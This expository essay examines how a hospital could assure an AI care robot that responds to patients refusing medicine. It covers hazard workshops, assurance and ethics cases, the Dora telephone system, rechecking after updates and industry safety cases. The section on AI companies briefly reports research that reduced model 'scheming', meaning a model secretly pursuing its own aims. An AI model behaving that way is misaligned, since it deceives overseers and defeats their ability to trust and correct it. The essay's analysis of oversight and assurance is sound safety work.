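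Even circular choices within a set may be defensible. The choice between hiding a pill and telling the daughter might depend on deception, while the choice between telling the daughter and leaving a refusal unreported might depend on danger. Someone could weigh each pair carefully and find that no common scale covers all three. Some wrongs may also be impossible to rank, but the experiment required a choice every time. Wasson and colleagues conclude that choices with no ranking give no grounds for attributing moral weighing to a model. That seems slightly too strong, since such choices rule out only weighing on a single scale.

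Haas and colleagues want models with many users to accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Wasson and colleagues suggest that the mixture test could measure this. They would reserve the 90% test for high-stakes settings with a fixed protocol, which probably include hospital wards. A mixture would be a strange way to respect different values on a ward, because the robot would need to find out what each patient wants. If it instead drew a ranking at random for each patient, a woman who wanted to be left alone might get the persistence that her neighbour would have welcomed.

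People are inconsistent as well. Wasson and colleagues cite studies in which the order or wording of moral scenarios changed human judgements, and they consider it unsettled whether models are more susceptible. They also cite a recent study finding that human moral judgements are transitive under suitable models of choice. So human inconsistency is a fair reason not to demand perfection from a machine, but it doesn't show that the failures in their experiment were normal.

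Before the robot acts, its software can also present the options to the model in both orders, in separate conversations, and call a nurse if the answers differ. This would catch many of the reversals that Wasson and colleagues found. A hospital can't easily run the same check on a nurse, because she would remember her first answer.

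## Arguing that the system is fit for use, and rechecking it after changes

The hospital might now have a checked rule base, a few proofs, a comparison with its nurses and several thousand test results. Somebody still has to decide whether this is enough evidence for the robot to start work, and take responsibility for the decision.

### From hazards to a release decision

Safety engineers begin by identifying what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the definitions from an international guide. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For the care robot, an out-of-date record of a patient's mental condition is a hazard. A hazardous event occurs if the robot relies on that record and accepts her refusal of a heart pill.

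Engineers first try to eliminate each hazard, for example by building a robot without arms so that it cannot force a pill into anyone's mouth. If they can't, they try to make the harm less likely or less severe. A named person, the risk owner, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

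This principle suits some ethical harms better than others. A hospital can reasonably weigh the price of a better sensor against a few unnecessary reminders. But if the nurses have said that the robot must never hide a pill in a patient's food, the hospital can't cite the price of a repair to excuse a robot that occasionally does.

Engineers also demand more evidence for more serious hazards. They assess the risk, set a target called a safety integrity level, and work out how far the safeguards have to reduce it. The car industry has its own version of these levels, and the aviation guidelines likewise reserve the strictest test coverage for the most critical software.

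Suppose patients on a ward refuse a vital drug 50 times a year, and the hospital will tolerate one dangerous acceptance in ten years. The safeguards may therefore fail in at most one refusal in 500. If the robot is the only safeguard, it must pass about 1,500 suitable test cases without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. If a nurse reviews every acceptance and catches nine errors in ten, the robot may fail once in 50, which takes only about 150 cases to show. The smaller number is enough only if she judges each case for herself. If she gets used to approving whatever the robot did, the ward loses its second safeguard even though the software is the same.

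Feakins and colleagues mention long-standing reservations about integrity levels even in ordinary safety work. Ethical integrity levels would also need agreement about which wrongs are most serious.

In regulated industries, an outside body then reviews the evidence. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment. Certification establishes that a system counts as "safe enough", but does not guarantee that it is safe. The paper also warns that certifiers often assume designers can list all the hazards in advance and that the list will not change. Neither assumption is reliable for a robot that makes decisions around sick people.

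### Looking for ethical hazards

Ordinary safety standards leave out many of the ways a robot can wrong someone. ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, covers hazards such as battery charging, unsafe movement and incorrect decisions, but *Robot Accident Investigation* notes that it includes no ethical hazards. The British standard BS 8611 defines an ethical hazard as "a potential source of ethical harm". According to *RoboTed* (2020), the 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards and risks in societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental groups. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) instead names the groups as physical, psychological, social and environmental, so designers would need to check the standard itself.

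A list of hazards can only contain those that somebody has already thought of. To look for others, *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts HAZOP, a workshop method from safety engineering. Participants choose one of a robot's functions and ask what would happen if it differed from what the user expects. Seven guide words, such as "more", "late" and "opposite", prompt them to imagine ways it could differ.

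The team tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot. One function has Ari judge from a user's face and activity that she may be lonely, then offer to set up a video call with a relative. Under "more", the participants imagined Ari misreading the user so often that she begins to doubt her own feelings. This hazard, which they called "erosion of confidence", was one of two they found that BS 8611 did not list. The other was that the user might come to think of company as a remedy for feeling bad instead of something to enjoy.

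The workshop produced 21 entries, but some hazards appear several times, leaving only about a dozen distinct hazards. The five participants were the researchers themselves, and no comparison group looked for hazards without the guide words. The study therefore shows that the method can be used, but not that it finds more hazards than an ordinary discussion would.

Menon and colleagues also gave Ari a medication reminder but did not analyse it. Here is how their guide words might apply to the care robot's reminders:

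| Guide word | What if the robot… | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| More | Reminds her more often than she expects? | She takes the pill just to be left alone |
| Less | Gives up sooner than she expects? | She concludes that the dose doesn't matter |
| Early | Arrives while she has visitors? | The visitors learn what she is being treated for |
| Late | Arrives after she has taken a pill from her own supply? | She takes a double dose |
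| Opposite | Makes her less willing to take her medicine? | She loses trust in the treatment |
| In addition | Also reports each refusal to her doctor? | She feels that the robot deceived her |
| Never | Fails to come? | She misses the dose because she has stopped keeping track herself |

The earlier checks could have missed several of these, because the robot's rules don't mention visitors or the patient's habit of relying on reminders. Patients and nurses would probably think of more.

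They would also have to judge how serious each hazard is, which may be harder than finding it. A doctor can estimate the medical consequences of a double dose, but there is no comparable scale for humiliation.

### An assurance case for the care robot

An assurance case connects all this evidence to the claim that the system is acceptable. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and its offshore industry did so after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) explains that engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence supporting those. The reasons are defeasible, meaning new evidence can overturn them.

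The main claim should include its limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints. The care robot needs the second kind, such as "The robot responds acceptably when competent adults on Ward 3 refuse a scheduled medicine, provided that a nurse can reach them within five minutes."

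A short case for that claim could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the serious hazards | Workshops with patients, families and nurses | A serious complaint about a harm that nobody listed |
| The rules are complete and consistent | Checks of all 27 combinations, deadlines and exceptions | A patient for whom the rules give no action, or two |
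| The program follows the rules | A proof that it never asks again after a third refusal in an hour | A counterexample, or a log showing that it did |
| Its choices match the nurses' judgement | A blind comparison on new cases | A pattern of errors, such as rarely accepting a refusal |
| Dangerous acceptances are rare enough | Failure-free tests and a nurse's review | A dangerous acceptance that the nurse also missed |
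| Its information is accurate and recent | Sensor tests and a limit on the age of each entry | A decision that depended on an outdated entry |
| Staff can explain its decisions and stop it | A drill on the ward | A nurse who cannot stop it in time |

Some of the claims about the robot would already fail. In the invented record of its third request, a six-hour-old entry may have decided the case. The robot also ignores patients' reasons for refusing. If those reasons matter to the nurses, the hospital should not release the robot until the designers have dealt with this.

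Evidence also needs an argument that connects it to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize one AI safety case for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without explaining how the evidence supports it. For the care robot, 1,500 passes support the claim about dangerous acceptances only if the cases resemble those on the ward, people judged them correctly, and the software has not changed since. A reviewer can challenge these assumptions only if somebody has written them down.

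### Arguing that the use of a system is ethical

The care robot's case is mostly about the patient who refuses her pill. Porter and colleagues propose a broader template that covers everyone the system affects. Its main claim is that using a system is ethically acceptable, by which they mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it in the intended context".

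To support this claim, a team fills in three tables. They list the benefits to each group, the remaining risks and the constraints on people's autonomy. The team then considers whether the distribution is fair. Porter and colleagues rule out three situations:

- A group bears risks and receives no benefit.
- A group bears risks for a minimal benefit and receives no compensation.
- The system unduly constrains the autonomy of someone it puts at risk.

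The first rule could apply to the patient in the bed next to the robot's user. The robot may wake her and let the user's visitors overhear her conversations, but she gains nothing if it brings her no medicine. The hospital would then have to make a change before using the robot, perhaps having it serve her too.

Finally, representatives of the groups and experts from several fields discuss the distribution and adjust it until everyone can accept it. Porter and colleagues recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, so that the most powerful group does not just get its way.

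It is hard to say what evidence would defeat the main claim. The team can reply to a patient's objection by saying it is unreasonable, and even if everyone agrees, somebody may have given in too easily. The rules about who bears the risks are easier to check, although the third rule depends on what "unduly" means.

That word caused difficulty in the template's first real trial. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied the template to Dora, an automated system that telephones patients after cataract surgery and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. There was already good evidence that Dora was accurate and convenient. Judged against the decisions of an eye doctor who did not know its recommendations, it had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%. In routine use, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call needed no further appointment.

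The ethics argument also covered Dora's effects on clinicians. Dora might free them from repetitive calls, but it could also leave them with only the difficult patients and deprive trainees of practice. Clinicians generally had no individual say in whether to use it, and it was unclear who would be liable if they followed a bad recommendation. Kaas and colleagues suggested clarifying who was responsible and letting patients choose to be called by a person.

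They found no clear case of an unfair combination of risks and benefits. But this assumed that the constraints on autonomy were not "undue", a question they had left open. The results were also interim, and the team had yet to bring in patient representatives and a wider range of clinicians. Three of the six authors worked for Dora's developer. The study was a review of a system already in routine use in the National Health Service, not a decision about whether to release it.

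Other researchers have proposed different forms of ethics case. In *E-LENS* (2025), the main claim is that an AI model meets ethical requirements based on its users' needs. The case can help decide whether to certify the model. This claim is easier to check than whether anyone could reasonably object, but the case is only as good as the requirements. *Fair by design* (2024) offers an open-source tool for building such cases.

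### Is there a pass mark for moral reliability?

None of the standards discussed here sets a threshold for moral reliability, such as a maximum rate of morally wrong verdicts or a minimum level of agreement with human judges.

BS 8611 only offers guidance on reducing ethical risks and on verifying or validating the measures that designers take. IEEE 7000 (2021) describes a process in which designers find out which values matter to the people affected, rank those values and trace them into the system's requirements. The levels in IEEE's transparency standard measure how much people can find out about a system, not how well it behaves.

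A manufacturer could therefore follow a careful process and still produce a robot that mishandles one refusal in ten. A hospital has to set its own limits, and Porter and colleagues do not specify any for harms such as psychological distress and loss of privacy.

A universal number might not help much anyway, because two hospitals with different referents could count different errors in the same robot, whereas people agree on what a plane crash is.

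### What to recheck after a change

An assurance case describes the system at one point in time. If the designers have kept a development trace, they can follow each change to the claims it affects:

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| A rule | Structural checks on the whole rule base, affected proofs, tests of the new rule and its interactions, and the comparison with nurses wherever verdicts changed |
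| A value ranking or certainty factor | Standard scenarios, borderline cases and the comparison with nurses |
| A language model's version | All tests of its behaviour, with the count of failure-free cases restarted |
| The ward or type of patient | Hazard analysis, the referent, the comparison with nurses and tests on representative cases |
| A sensor or data source | Accuracy tests, and borderline cases that depend on its readings |

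A new language model needs the most rechecking because engineers cannot tell which behaviours have changed by inspecting it. An update that improves its medical knowledge might also make it more insistent with patients. The hospital's contract should require the supplier to give notice of every update, because otherwise the hospital may not know that its evidence is out of date.

Moving the robot to another ward affects the evidence that its rules are the right ones. A proof that the program follows those rules still holds if the software and the proof's assumptions stay the same.

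Some systems change themselves by learning their users' values. Dennis and Fisher propose a recheck against standard scenarios, and the smart home shows how this could work. Suppose its designers have repaired it so that it evacuates during a fire at night. The residents then keep switching off the lights, so the home changes the value of having the lights on from −1 to −11. The value of people being safe is still +10, so evacuating at night now totals −1. This breaks the rule that the total must be above zero, and the home will again fail to evacuate. A daytime evacuation doesn't need the lights and still totals +10, so the recheck would find the fault only if its scenarios included a fire at night.

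Dennis and Fisher propose this but report no trial of it. Their proposal is for systems that store what they learn as explicit rules or rankings. The home should probably also keep its old values until a person has reviewed the new ones, since a fire could start before the review is finished.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a related check on whether a system is still operating within the limits of its certification. Engineers write software monitors for the assumptions in the safety case. In one example, an uncrewed aircraft must report its status every second, but its antenna is damaged. The monitor detects that the aircraft may no longer meet this requirement. The aircraft then works out whether it can still transmit, find another way to continue safely or make an emergency landing.

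They call this "self-certification", but the system only detects that it has left the approved conditions, or is about to, and tries to keep the problem from getting worse. It does not approve itself for new conditions. The care robot could similarly pass a patient's refusal to a nurse, instead of deciding for itself, if a nurse last updated the record of the patient's mental condition more than two hours ago.

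### Watching the robot and stopping it

Monitors detect only problems that somebody expected, so the hospital should also track complaints, decisions that nurses reverse and the proportion of refusals the robot accepts. If it accepted 40% during the trial and accepts 25% a few months later, the patients may have changed, or the robot may be getting worse information. Staff would need to check individual decisions to find out which. New problems from the ward also belong in the hazard log, where safety engineers record known hazards and the work on them.

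Porter and colleagues argue that the people a system puts at risk should be able to intervene, which requires enough time, knowledge and skill, and controls they can reach. A patient should be able to end the conversation, and any nurse should be able to stop the robot immediately. The risk owner should decide whether to restart it after a serious failure, and needs to know what went wrong.

Relying on clinicians to step in can conflict with the reason for using the system. Dora can call 80 patients at once, but no clinician could follow that many conversations and intervene. Kaas and colleagues found that patients could hang up whenever they liked, while clinicians had less power to intervene once the calls had begun. They worried that clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control. A nurse who can stop a system but has 12 other patients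 to look after could be in much the same position.

Stopping the robot can also cause harm, because patients may be waiting for their medicine. A safe stop should therefore include an alert to staff that lists the patients who still need their doses.

### Safety cases at AI companies

Developers of large AI models have started to use the language of safety cases. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposed them for advanced AI and described sixteen arguments developers could use. It rated each argument for practicality, strength and how well it would work for very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three.

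In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic has since replaced the 2024 policy they cite. Anthropic also published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* in 2024, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have written sketches and templates. The sketches and templates are examples of how a safety case might be argued, and a policy that mentions safety cases is not a safety case for a particular model.

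Developers do publish some of the material a case would need. Their system cards, the reports that accompany new models, describe risks and the measures taken against them. Feakins and colleagues also see an implicit argument about risk reduction in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reduced the rate of scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. A full case would also explain whether the remaining risk is acceptable in a particular use, and who accepted it.

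Even a complete safety case of this kind might not help a hospital much, because the 2024 proposal was about catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model could be very unlikely to cause one and still keep bothering every patient who refuses medication.

### Objections to assurance cases

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look mainly for evidence in its favour. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, a critic of AI safety cases, who thinks that writing them has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. This describes good practice, but a company in a hurry may not follow it.

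It helps to state in advance which findings would defeat each claim, and to pay somebody outside the project to look for them. Another proposal is to have reviewers read a "risk case", which sets out the system's dangers, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that reading both would be a bad idea, and courts also hear from both sides before they decide.

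A second worry is that ethics will become paperwork. Munn calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Porter and colleagues answer that their template defines its terms, makes people discuss trade-offs and is not a checklist. They also expect regulators to use ethical frameworks more, and companies to find them harder to ignore as a result. This would give the principles some force, but it would also give companies a reason to produce the required documents as cheaply as possible.

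Another objection, from Feakins and colleagues, is that AI safety cases rely on the reputation of industries whose methods they mostly don't use. Supporters point out that aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, but in those industries the argument covers a system's whole life, while many AI proposals concentrate on tests shortly before release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed flight tests. A developer could reply that AI is too new for the older methods, but Feakins and colleagues argue that hazard analysis and risk management do transfer, though they accept that some mathematical methods may not. A narrower argument may still be better than none, as long as developers don't cite the older industries' record in support of it.

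Ethics cases have a similar problem, because no record comparable to aviation's accident counts shows whether they prevent moral failures. Porter and colleagues suggest judging their template by whether people can use it, whether it reveals issues that other methods miss and whether it leads to real changes. The Dora study gives some support on the first two, but on the third it offers only suggested changes. Habli is an author of the template, the Dora study and the critique of AI safety cases, so a trial by an unconnected team would be especially useful.
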